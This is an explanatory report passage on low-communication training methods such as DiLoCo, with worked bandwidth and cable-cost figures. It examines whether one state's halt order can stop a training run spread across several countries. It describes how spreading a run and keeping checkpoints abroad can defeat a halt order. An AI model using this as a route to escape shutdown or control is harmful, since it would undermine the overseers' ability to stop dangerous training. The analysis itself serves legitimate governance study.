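# Training one AI model across several countries: low-bandwidth methods, their cost, and what a single state's halt order can still stop

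## Training runs, halt orders and the choice between moving and spreading

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model from data. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and until recently those chips were almost always in a single data center. A government that wanted to stop such a run had to deal with only one building and one operator. Since about 2023, researchers have published training methods that let distant data centers work on the same model over much slower connections, and the data centers don't have to be in the same country. A developer that expects a halt order could therefore spread one run across several jurisdictions.

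### What happens during training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a fixed procedure for using them to turn an input into an output. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

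Training adjusts a model's weights, or parameters, in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of training text, and the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. From the errors, the chips compute the gradient, a list showing how the total error would change if each parameter rose slightly. Software called the optimizer then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Most optimizers also store running averages of earlier gradients, called the optimizer state, which take one or two numbers per parameter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps.

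Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer state, so that a run can resume after a crash. If the optimizer stores two averages per parameter and each number takes 32 bits, a checkpoint for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size takes up about 8 terabytes, which fits on a handful of ordinary hard disks.

A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Pretraining a model of the simplest design takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on several continents. The run used a trillion tokens and so took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. California's vetoed bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,700 times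 as much, if the computing cost more than $100 million.

Pretraining is the stage just described, in which the model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes the better attempts more likely. Pretraining is harder to spread over long distances because it places much heavier demands on the connections between machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that in pretraining every prediction feeds a weight update, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may run a thousand times for each update. Machines that only write attempts need a fresh copy of the weights occasionally, and they send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with a gradient. According to Epoch AI, developers often let the copy lag two to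 five steps behind the current version.

### Why large runs have stayed in one place

The standard way to put more chips on a run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a replica, a full working copy of the model, and all replicas begin a step with identical parameters. The software divides the batch among them. Each replica computes a gradient from its own share of the data, the replicas exchange and average their gradients, and every replica then applies the same update. In the simplest form, with N replicas and equal shares,

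new parameters = old parameters − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where g₁ is the gradient from the first replica, and so on. The average over equal shares is the same as the gradient over the whole batch, so N replicas arrive at the result that one enormous machine would have produced. This holds only while the exchange takes place at every step. Replicas that skip it drift apart, and simply averaging them after a long gap gives a much worse model.

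The time lost to that exchange depends on the connection. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process. If synchronization takes 1 second more, as it might inside a data center, the chips are idle for a fifth of the time. If it takes 60 seconds, as it might over the public internet, they compute for only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. The link is also unused while the chips compute and then carries all the data at once, so the developer must pay for peak bandwidth.

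A slow link makes training a large model impractical. Epoch AI estimates how long DeepSeek-V3 would have needed at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, typical for a household. At each step, sending the gradient out and receiving the average back means two transfers of 671 billion numbers at 32 bits each, which takes about 8 days. Over 235,000 steps, that comes to some 5,000 years. No serious developer would join data centers by household connections, and a commercial fiber line can carry thousands of times more. But the calculation explains why builders of large models paid for very fast networks inside one building and kept the run there. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips in such a building updating each other several times a second.

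Training across distant sites depends on both bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency, the delay before a message begins to arrive. A developer can get more bandwidth by leasing more fiber, but latency cannot fall below the travel time of light in glass. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal on a 6,000-kilometer route takes at least 30 milliseconds each way. That delay is minor for replicas that exchange gradients every few seconds. But a large replica itself occupies many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times within a single step, and the same delay between those chips would make training far too slow. This is a good reason to keep each replica inside one site, meaning a data center or a group of neighboring ones with fast internal links. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale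 Model Training* also treats latency separately from the general problem of moving data. It estimates that data movement starts to limit training at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and places a "latency wall" a thousand times higher.

The newer methods reduce the bandwidth needed between sites. DiLoCo, the best known, lets each site train alone for up to several hundred steps before the sites share results.

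Regulation developed around single clusters with fast internal networks. California's bill defined a computing cluster as machines joined by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Under that definition, sites joined only by slower lines would have counted as separate clusters. But the bill's threshold for models counted the computation used to train a model, wherever it took place, so a developer could not have escaped the main duties just by dividing the run among sites.

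### What a halt order has to achieve

A halt order here means a binding instruction from a state to stop a training run. The state can issue one only if it knows the run exists. The order succeeds only if the computation stops and nobody continues training the model from where it left off. An order that only stops the computation may set the developer back by no more than the time between the last checkpoint and the next cluster becoming available.

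Few legal texts spell this out, though California's bill came close. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, including plain copies. For the model and the copies, the duty covered only those the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to a checkpoint held by someone else.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the technical capabilities governments would need for a coordinated worldwide halt. Two of them correspond to the two results above. Authorities need to know where the chips are before they can inspect them or shut them off, and they need to keep the weights from spreading, since control may become impossible once many parties hold a copy. A single state is in a weaker position than a worldwide coalition because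 it controls only the chips on its own territory and has only the power over the developer that its law provides.

There is an awkwardness in the goal itself. Barnett and colleagues want a halt to be reversible once safety is assured, and that argues for keeping the weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that two members introduced in July 2026, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights, partly so that investigators can study what went wrong. Yet preserved weights are exactly what a developer needs in order to carry on elsewhere. A state that wants to keep its options open has to guard the checkpoint as well as stop the chips. (The bill is a poor model for a halt order in another respect. The powers it lists concern running a finished system and giving users access to it, and it applies to companies that already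 sell such access. It does not mention stopping a training run.)

The clearest recent example of a state stopping a frontier developer also concerned finished models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone; access returned in stages, ending on July 1. A single order was enough because Anthropic controlled all access to the models. Perez, a law professor, doubts that future cases will be so simple. He warns that when AI agents are already at work, "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere". This applies at least as well to a training run with replicas in four countries. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed contained binding requirements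 about stopping. The emergency shutdown powers that California and members of Congress put forward in November 2026 were still proposals later that month (Bureau of AI, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*).

### Relocation and spreading

A developer that wants to finish a run despite a halt order can respond in two ways. The first is relocation, which means stopping the run in one country and resuming it in another. The developer needs a recent checkpoint, the training data, the code, and a second cluster of suitable size that is free or can be cleared of other work. It moves the model across the border once, and the run is then in one place again, under a new government that can issue its own halt order.

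Spreading means dividing the run in advance among sites in several states. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites merge their updates at intervals. If one state closes the site on its territory, the others still have the model, missing only the updates that site had made since the last merge. They also have the chips to continue training, so nobody has to smuggle out a checkpoint or find an empty cluster. An order against one site therefore removes some computing power but does little to stop the run.

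The two responses also differ in when they burden the developer. Relocation requires little until an order arrives, but then the developer loses time and needs spare capacity abroad. Spreading has to be in place beforehand and adds overhead every day of the run, through data sent between sites and any extra computation needed to match a model trained at one site. A developer that thinks an order unlikely may well decline to take on that overhead. Spreading also exposes the run to orders from more governments. If a run is split evenly across five countries, any one of them can halt a fifth of its chips. The case for spreading therefore depends on whether it prevents every single state from stopping the run, and on what the developer gives up in return.

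A state could not infer that a company intends to resist a halt order just because its training run is spread out. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A company might divide its run because the local grid can't supply enough power, and find later that this also made the run harder to halt.

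### Distributed and decentralized runs

How much harder this is depends on who runs the sites. Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for two arrangements that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates a run over several physically distant pools of computing power. In decentralized training, a community contributes the computing power and no central entity coordinates it. Others use the terms more loosely. Epoch AI's dozen sites would be distributed training under these definitions, although the article's title uses the word "decentralized". Epoch AI does make the same basic distinction, separating one company's linked data centers from machines that many owners pool over the internet.

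Kryś and colleagues place the possibilities on a chart with two axes, the number of parties that contribute and the number of locations.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 |

INTELLECT-1 belongs in the lower row because many parties lent it machines, but the definition also requires that there be no coordinator, and no run had fully met that requirement when the paper appeared in 2025. On their conference slides, Kryś and colleagues add "to be achieved" after the phrase about having no central entity. They explain that a run can still have a center if all synchronization passes through one server, or if one organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. Machines would join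 without anyone's approval, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and pass the current state of the model to newcomers.

When a state tries to enforce a halt order, the coordinator matters more than the number of owners, because a distributed run has a coordinator who can be given the order. If the coordinating company is within the state's reach, one instruction might stop sites in every country, subject to what the law allows. If the company is abroad and only one site is on the state's territory, the state can close that site, but the company can direct the others to continue. The same run may therefore be easy for one government to stop and nearly impossible for another. The sites are at least conspicuous, and Epoch AI considers computing power easy to track when it is in large data centers, even many of them joined by dedicated fiber.

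In a fully decentralized run, the state could compel each contributor within its borders to disconnect, but no one could end the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the "no off-switch" problem. The software for such runs has to handle volunteers leaving without notice, so it would handle the loss of a whole country in much the same way, provided enough machines remained elsewhere. The small size of these runs has limited the problem so far. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading models.

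## How much data has to cross between countries

The link speed needed for a training run across several countries can be calculated from figures that developers often publish: model size, batch size, computing power at the sites, and the number of steps between synchronizations.

### The bandwidth formula

The simplest way to combine updates is for every site to send its own to every other site. With M sites and an update of S bytes, each site sends (M − 1) × S bytes, or nine full copies if there are ten sites. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training produces, describes a widely used alternative called ring all-reduce. The sites form a ring, and each cuts its update into M equal parts and sends only to the next site.

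Take three sites, A, B and C. In the first round A sends part 1 to B, B sends part 2 to C, and C sends part 3 to A. Each receiver adds its own version of the part that has just arrived. In the second round the sites pass these partial sums on and the next site adds its share, so that each site now holds one part summed over all three. Two more rounds carry the finished parts around the ring until every site has the whole sum. By then each site has sent four parts, each a third of the update. For M sites there are 2(M − 1) rounds, and each site sends

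data sent per synchronization = 2 × (M − 1) / M × S

The factor in front of S is 1 for two sites, 1.33 for three and 1.8 for ten, and it never reaches 2. A developer that splits the same chips among ten countries instead of three therefore needs links only about a third faster. The message also doesn't grow with the number of chips at a site, because the chips can first add up their gradients over the internal network and send only the total.

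The sites have to finish this exchange in a time comparable to the computing they do between synchronizations. If a step takes t seconds and the sites synchronize every H steps (H is the synchronization interval), a transfer that takes exactly as long as the computing needs a link of

bits per second = 8 × 2 × (M − 1) / M × S / (H × t)

where the 8 converts bytes to bits. Latency adds a further delay. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, puts it at 2(M − 1) times the delay of a single message, one for each round. For three sites whose messages take 30 milliseconds to arrive, that is 0.12 seconds per synchronization.

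### A run the size of Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good worked example because few developers have documented a run of this size so fully. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, in batches of 16 million tokens for the main part of training. Meta used up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips in one data center building, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

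Suppose a developer divided a similar run among three countries, with 4,000 such chips at each site. If we round the model to 400 billion parameters and the training data to 16 trillion tokens, the run takes 6 × 400 billion × 16 trillion = 3.84 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 12,000 chips together perform 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. With 16 million tokens per batch, the run has a million steps of 8 seconds each.

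In ordinary training, the sites exchange gradients at every step. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is 800 gigabytes, and each site sends four thirds of that, about 1,070 gigabytes. Sending that in 8 seconds requires a link of about 1.07 terabits per second (Tbps), or 1,070 gigabits per second (Gbps).

In low-communication training, the sites synchronize only every 100 steps, which gives them 100 times as long for each transfer. They then merge the total change each has made to the parameters since the last synchronization, rounded to 4 bits per number, which cuts the data to a quarter. Together, these measures reduce the bandwidth the link needs by a factor of 400, to about 2.7 Gbps.

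| Three sites, 400 billion parameters | Every step, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Data each site sends per synchronization | 1,070 GB | 267 GB |
| Computing time between synchronizations | 8 seconds | 800 seconds |
| Link if the transfer may last as long as the computing | 1.07 Tbps | 2.7 Gbps |
| Link if the transfer may last 5% as long | 21 Tbps | 53 Gbps |
| Data each site sends over the whole run | 1.07 million TB | 2,700 TB |

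The lower speeds in the table are minimums. If the chips waited during each transfer, a 1.07 Tbps link would double the length of the run. Ordinary training can avoid some of this wait because the gradients for the model's last layers are ready before those for the first, so the site can start sending them early. But the next step cannot begin until the averaged gradient is back. Sites that synchronize only occasionally can avoid more of the wait, and newer variants let them keep training while an update is in transit. The 5% row assumes no overlap between training and transfer, so a real run would fall between the two rows.

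The bandwidth needed also depends on numerical precision. Meta's engineers added up gradients across groups of chips at 32 bits to keep training stable. Using 32 bits for the whole exchange would double the ordinary figure to about 2.1 Tbps.

Over a 10 Gbps business internet connection, each 16-bit exchange would take about 14 minutes, and a million of them would take 27 years. The compressed exchange would take three and a half minutes for every 13 minutes of computing, so training would take only about a quarter longer even if a site stopped work while it waited. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026), an annual survey of the telecommunications market, lists $0.07 per megabit per second per month as the lowest price for internet service at this speed in the most competitive cities, or about $700 a month for the whole connection.

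### Larger runs

A larger model has more parameters to send, but each step also takes longer to compute. In the simplest design, where every parameter is used to process every token, these two effects cancel out. The bandwidth needed is then proportional to the sites' combined computing speed divided by the batch size, so doubling the number of chips doubles it and doubling the batch size halves it.

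Developers cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely, because extra tokens barely improve the gradient beyond a point called the critical batch size. Epoch AI cites research finding that this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Computing power has grown faster than batches can at that rate, so ordinary training needs increasingly fast links.

Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. This raises the bandwidth requirement because the sites must exchange gradients for all the parameters, while the computing time depends only on the active ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, about 7 times the 288 billion that are active for any one token. Epoch AI puts this ratio at 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

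The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times the example above. Only informal guesses exist for the leading models of 2026. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* considers about 10²⁷ FLOP reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos. Suppose three sites performed 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 93 days, with batches of 63 million tokens as in DeepSeek-V3's training. Ordinary synchronization would need at least 7 Tbps if all parameters were active, about 50 Tbps at Behemoth's ratio of total to active parameters, and nearly 130 Tbps at DeepSeek-V3's. With 100 steps between synchronizations and 4 bits per number, these fall to about 18, 120 and 320 Gbps. Telecommunications carriers routinely lease 100 Gbps channels, so four would cover even the most demanding case.

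### Ordinary training over dedicated fiber

A developer with enough money can keep the ordinary method, with no loss of model quality, and pay for faster links.

In 2025, NVIDIA tested training across two sites with Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It compared the training speed of 3,072 chips in one Chicago data center with that of the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. The split system ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance that went into useful calculation fell from 51% to 49%.

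Three techniques kept the loss small. The chips in each data center first combined their gradients among themselves, so only the combined result had to cross the long link. The software also cut the messages into chunks and sent them while other work continued. And each data center kept its own complete set of optimizer data, so none of it had to travel. NVIDIA sells the chips and publishes the software, so it had an interest in a good result. It does not state the capacity of the link. The test covered only two sites in one country, both belonging to Oracle's cloud service. Still, it shows that ordinary training of a model almost as large as Llama 3.1 405B can tolerate a delay of this length.

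In October 2025, Epoch AI published a plan for a far larger training run, using 10 gigawatts. It would place data centers next to 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connect them with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

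The required bandwidth depends on the time per step. Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. It limits each synchronization to a quarter of a second, so that the run would take at most 5% longer even if the chips sat idle meanwhile. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is about 1.1 petabits. The design sends data around the ring in both directions at once, which halves the load that the formula above gives for each direction. With links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps), the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds, and light's travel time along the fiber adds 24 milliseconds.

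Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for laying 4,800 kilometers of fiber and $120 million for switches. That would add less than 1% to the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. Nobody has built such a system, and Epoch AI lists drawbacks not included in the price: each long link adds a point of failure, saving checkpoints becomes more complicated, and the builder needs permits from many authorities. On land, at least, neither the price of bandwidth nor the speed of light rules out ordinary training over thousands of kilometers.

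### What an ocean changes

The same design would be much harder to build between continents. MAREA, a cable from Virginia Beach to Sopelana in Spain, has a capacity of 200 Tbps, according to *Marea*, a page by Telxius, one of its operators. One of Epoch AI's links would need thirty such cables, and a ring with sites on both shores would need sixty because it has to cross the Atlantic twice.

Newer cables carry more, but still far less than 6 Pbps. *Anjana Is Ready* (2025), an industry blog post, gives a capacity of 480 Tbps for Meta's cable between South Carolina and Santander. Tomás (2025), in *AWS announces Fastnet cable to boost transatlantic AI*, reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is planning a cable from Maryland to Ireland for 2028 with a capacity of over 320 Tbps. A 420 Tbps cable between the United States and Japan is due in 2029, and AWS's *Sta’O’Nuk* lists training language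 models across distributed infrastructure among the cable's uses. Brodsky (2026), in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, counts all the public internet capacity between countries, and a single 6 Pbps link would be more than two and a half times that total. TeleGeography puts the international bandwidth in use in 2024, including the private networks of the big technology companies, at just over 6.4 Pbps.

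Land routes can carry more data than submarine cables mainly because they can have more fibers. Epoch AI assumes 120 fiber pairs in one trench on land, each carrying 51 Tbps. Digging accounts for most of the cost, so extra pairs are cheap. At sea, Anjana has 24 pairs and the planned Pacific cable 20, and each pair carries about 20 Tbps, so a 6 Pbps crossing would take some 300 pairs. Money might not be the main obstacle for a project that spends $240 billion on buildings and servers. Brodsky (2026), in *Building Tomorrow's Internet*, values all the submarine cables planned worldwide for 2026 to 2029 at a little over $16 billion. But cables take years to build, so a developer would have to start before a halt order became likely.

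Latency is a smaller problem. Light needs about 33 milliseconds to travel the length of MAREA. If all three links in the Llama-sized example were that long, the four rounds of an exchange would add 0.13 seconds, or less than 2%, to each 8-second step. Two Atlantic crossings would add 66 milliseconds to each synchronization in Epoch AI's design and raise the worst-case delay from about 4.5% to just under 6%.

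At the scale of Llama 3.1, the Atlantic is hardly an obstacle even to ordinary training. According to TeleGeography, a 100 Gbps channel between Johannesburg and London cost $32,272 a month at the end of 2024, 5.9 times the price between London and New York, which implies about $5,500 for the Atlantic channel. Eleven Atlantic channels would supply the minimum of 1.07 Tbps for about $60,000 a month. Holding the delay to about 5% would take 21 Tbps, which would cost roughly $1.2 million a month for each crossing, before installation and local connections, and would use a tenth of the capacity of a cable like MAREA. A company with 12,000 H100 chips could afford that, if anyone will lease it so much capacity.

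The main difficulty is obtaining cable capacity. TeleGeography's *European Bandwidth Market* finds that content providers such as Google and Meta deploy 93% of transatlantic capacity and that little of it reaches the wholesale market. Blackman, in *Atlantic crossing*, reports from a 2026 industry panel that seven of the 21 Atlantic cables are nearing retirement and that wholesale capacity could run short by 2027. Yet Brodsky writes that use of cables on the major routes has only recently passed half of their potential capacity. Several of the companies that control the cables also train leading models or rent out the chips to do so. One of them might spread an ordinary training run across the Atlantic on capacity it already owns, while a developer without its own cables would have to find a company willing to lease it capacity.

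Relying on a few cables also makes ordinary training fragile. According to AWS, about 200 cable cuts occur worldwide each year, mostly from fishing and dragged anchors. After three cables failed off Yemen in February 2024, the threat of attacks on shipping kept repair vessels away for five months. A run that synchronizes every 8 seconds stalls almost at once when it loses its only link, unless the remaining sites continue without the one they can't reach.

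Low-communication training would greatly reduce the cable capacity needed, even at the scale of Epoch AI's design. If the 23 sites exchanged 4-bit updates every 100 steps and kept computing during the transfer, each link would need roughly 0.6 Tbps in each direction, or six leased channels. Nobody has trained a model of that size this way, and the figure holds only if the model still learns well when its copies train separately for 100 steps at a time.

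## DiLoCo: synchronizing hundreds of steps apart

The idea of training copies of a model separately for many steps came from work on mobile phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) presented federated averaging, a method for training models on private data without copying it to a data center. Each phone trains its own copy of the model for a while, then a server averages the copies and sends the result back. This took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronizing at every step.

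Local SGD is the same procedure on machines in a cluster. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that several machines can average their parameters only every H steps and still learn as fast as if they averaged at every step, provided H grows no faster than the square root of the length of the run. The proof covers only convex problems, in which the loss (the error that training reduces) is shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so only experiments could show whether language models tolerate long intervals between averaging.

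### One round, step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, adapts federated averaging to language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a round that works as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Site i takes H inner steps on its own share of the data and arrives at θᵢ. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models.
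3. The site computes its outer gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The M sites average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An outer optimizer uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and the next round starts from the result.

The simplest outer step would be θ − Δ, which is just the average of the replicas. DiLoCo uses SGD with Nesterov momentum instead, which carries over part of the earlier updates. In the form given by Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, the update is

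new u = β × old u + Δ

new θ = θ − α × (β × new u + Δ)

where α is the outer learning rate, β is the momentum, and u is a running total of past outer gradients that starts at zero. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives plain averaging.

If a single parameter starts at 10 and two sites reach 9.0 and 9.4 after their inner steps, their outer gradients are 1.0 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.8. With the values DiLoCo uses, α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the running total u becomes 0.8. The parameter then moves by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8) = 1.064, to 8.936, whereas plain averaging would have moved it to 9.2.

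Only the outer gradients cross borders. Each site keeps its own AdamW running averages of past gradients from one round to the next. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that keeping them between rounds differs from the standard federated method. Douillard and colleagues also tried synchronizing these averages, but this tripled the data to send and did not improve the model much.

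In the 2023 experiments, a single server computed the outer step. In later versions, every site computes it from the same average, so no machine has a special role and every site has the full shared model after each round.

### What momentum adds

Suppose the mean outer gradient in the example is 0.8 again in the second round. The running total rises to 1.52, and the parameter moves by 1.52, up from 1.06 in the first round. If the mean stayed at 0.8, the moves would level off at 5.6 per round, seven times what plain averaging gives. If it instead alternated between 0.8 and −0.8, the moves would settle at about 0.83 in each direction and cancel out. Momentum therefore amplifies changes that persist from round to round and has little effect on others.

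Momentum probably helps because averaging shortens the update, and momentum makes up some of the lost distance. After hundreds of separate steps, the replicas' outer gradients point in quite different directions and partly cancel. When the replicas trained on different kinds of text, Douillard and colleagues found that the length of the averaged outer gradient was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replicas, so with eight replicas it would be a little over a third as long as with one. Plain averaging and Adam both did worse as outer optimizers. Part of the gain from the outer step does not come from merging replicas, because a single replica also learned faster when it applied that step to its own progress every 500 steps.

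Momentum can also overshoot. If 9.2 had been the best value in the example, 8.936 would already be past it. Old gradients also fade slowly. With β = 0.9, an outer gradient takes between six and seven rounds to lose half its weight, or about 3,300 inner steps at H = 500. *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (2026) warns that such outdated gradients can distort the merge. Sharma and colleagues worked out exactly when the outer step becomes unstable for bowl-shaped losses. More local steps make training more stable above a certain inner batch size and less stable below it. Adding replicas reduces the noise, but the number needed for stability can grow exponentially with H. The old settings may therefore no longer work if a developer changes the interval or the number of sites.

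### Why replicas drift apart

Replicas start each round with identical parameters and separate because they train on different text. Stich proved that their average squared distance from the mean is at most

4 × η² × G² × H²

where η is the learning rate and G limits the size of the gradients. The distance itself can then grow in proportion to H. That is a worst case, in which each replica keeps heading in its own direction. If the differences between replicas are mostly random noise, many of them cancel, and the distance should grow only with the square root of H.

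Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that fit the milder prediction. They trained eight replicas of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and recorded the largest distance between any replica and the average of all eight. They also recorded perplexity, which expresses how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

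| Synchronization interval | Largest distance from the average | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (ordinary training) | 0 | 17.53 |
| 100 steps | 65.5 | 18.65 |
| 500 steps | 148.1 | 22.67 |
| 1,000 steps | 204.2 | 28.17 |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplied the distance by 3.1, and the square root of 10 is 3.2.

Drift matters because the average of two good models may perform worse than either. A network's parameters work in combination, and two replicas may learn the same thing through different combinations, which averaging can disrupt. Averaging helps while the replicas are close together, because the loss around them is roughly bowl-shaped, but it becomes riskier the longer they train apart.

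Very short intervals can also hurt. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to outer gradients that are small and noisy when the replicas have taken only a few steps. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of DiLoCo on a 134-million-parameter model with four replicas, changing only the interval. The loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) was 3.03 with 5 steps between synchronizations, 2.96 with 10 to 30, and 3.02 with 75.

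### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments used models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. In the main test, a 150-million-parameter model first trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas of it then trained for another 64,000 steps, synchronizing every 500, for a total of 128 outer steps. Douillard and colleagues compared the result with several ordinary runs that started from the same point.

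| Method | Training time | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training, batch 8 times larger | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat the ordinary run that used eight times as many chips, while communicating 500 times less often. But a single replica doing the same computation in sequence produced a better model (last row), so spreading the work saved time but wasted some of the computation. Adding replicas beyond eight made little difference, although each one added computation. Perplexity was 15.02 with eight replicas, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64.

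In the main test, each replica trained on a different cluster of similar documents. The final perplexity was about the same as when the text was divided randomly (15.02 against 15.08). This is convenient for a run across several countries, since a site could train on local data that it is not allowed to export.

Two other tests varied how many replicas contributed. In the first, each replica's outer gradient had a fixed chance of being lost, and a replica whose gradient was lost continued from its own parameters until the next round. Even when half of all updates were lost and the data differed between replicas, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, though training became less steady. In the second test, the number of replicas changed halfway through. Going from eight to four gave about the same result as going from four to eight, so the result depended on the total amount of computation. However,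 the text in that test was divided randomly, so removing replicas did not remove any distinct material.

The researchers expected larger models to suffer less from averaging, and found that synchronizing every 1,000 steps raised perplexity by just 2.9% compared with every 50. In newer tests, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that going from 100 steps to 1,000 made little difference at 160 million parameters but clearly hurt at 600 million and 1.5 billion. Part of the damage at 1.5 billion may come from the shortness of the test, since 10 billion tokens made only about 19,000 steps, or 19 outer steps at the longest interval. Their models also started from scratch. Still, the evidence from larger models supports intervals of around 100 steps much better than 500 or more. Even at 100 steps, DiLoCo's perplexity after 30 billion tokens was 15.52, against 14.85 for ordinary training. *Communication-Efficient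 Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo, and Prime Intellect used the method for INTELLECT-1.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo sends less data overall but still sends it in bursts. At each outer step the sites exchange the whole model at once while the chips wait, so the developer must either pay for peak bandwidth or accept long pauses. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues measured the pauses with four replicas of a 500-million-parameter model that synchronized every 30 steps. Each round took 52 seconds of computing, and the exchange added 49 seconds over a 0.5 Gbps link or 5 seconds over a 5 Gbps link.

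Streaming DiLoCo, published by Google researchers in 2025, makes three changes. The first divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them in turn. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and Douillard and colleagues put three layers in each fragment. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, the first would synchronize at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains separately for 100 steps between synchronizations, and the total amount of data sent stays the same, but it is sent in smaller bursts. A model with 108 layers has 36 fragments, so each burst is one thirty-sixth the size of a full synchronization.

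The second change lets the chips continue training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the averaged update arrives, the local copy of that fragment has already moved on. The site applies the outer step to the older version of the fragment and then blends the result with its current one:

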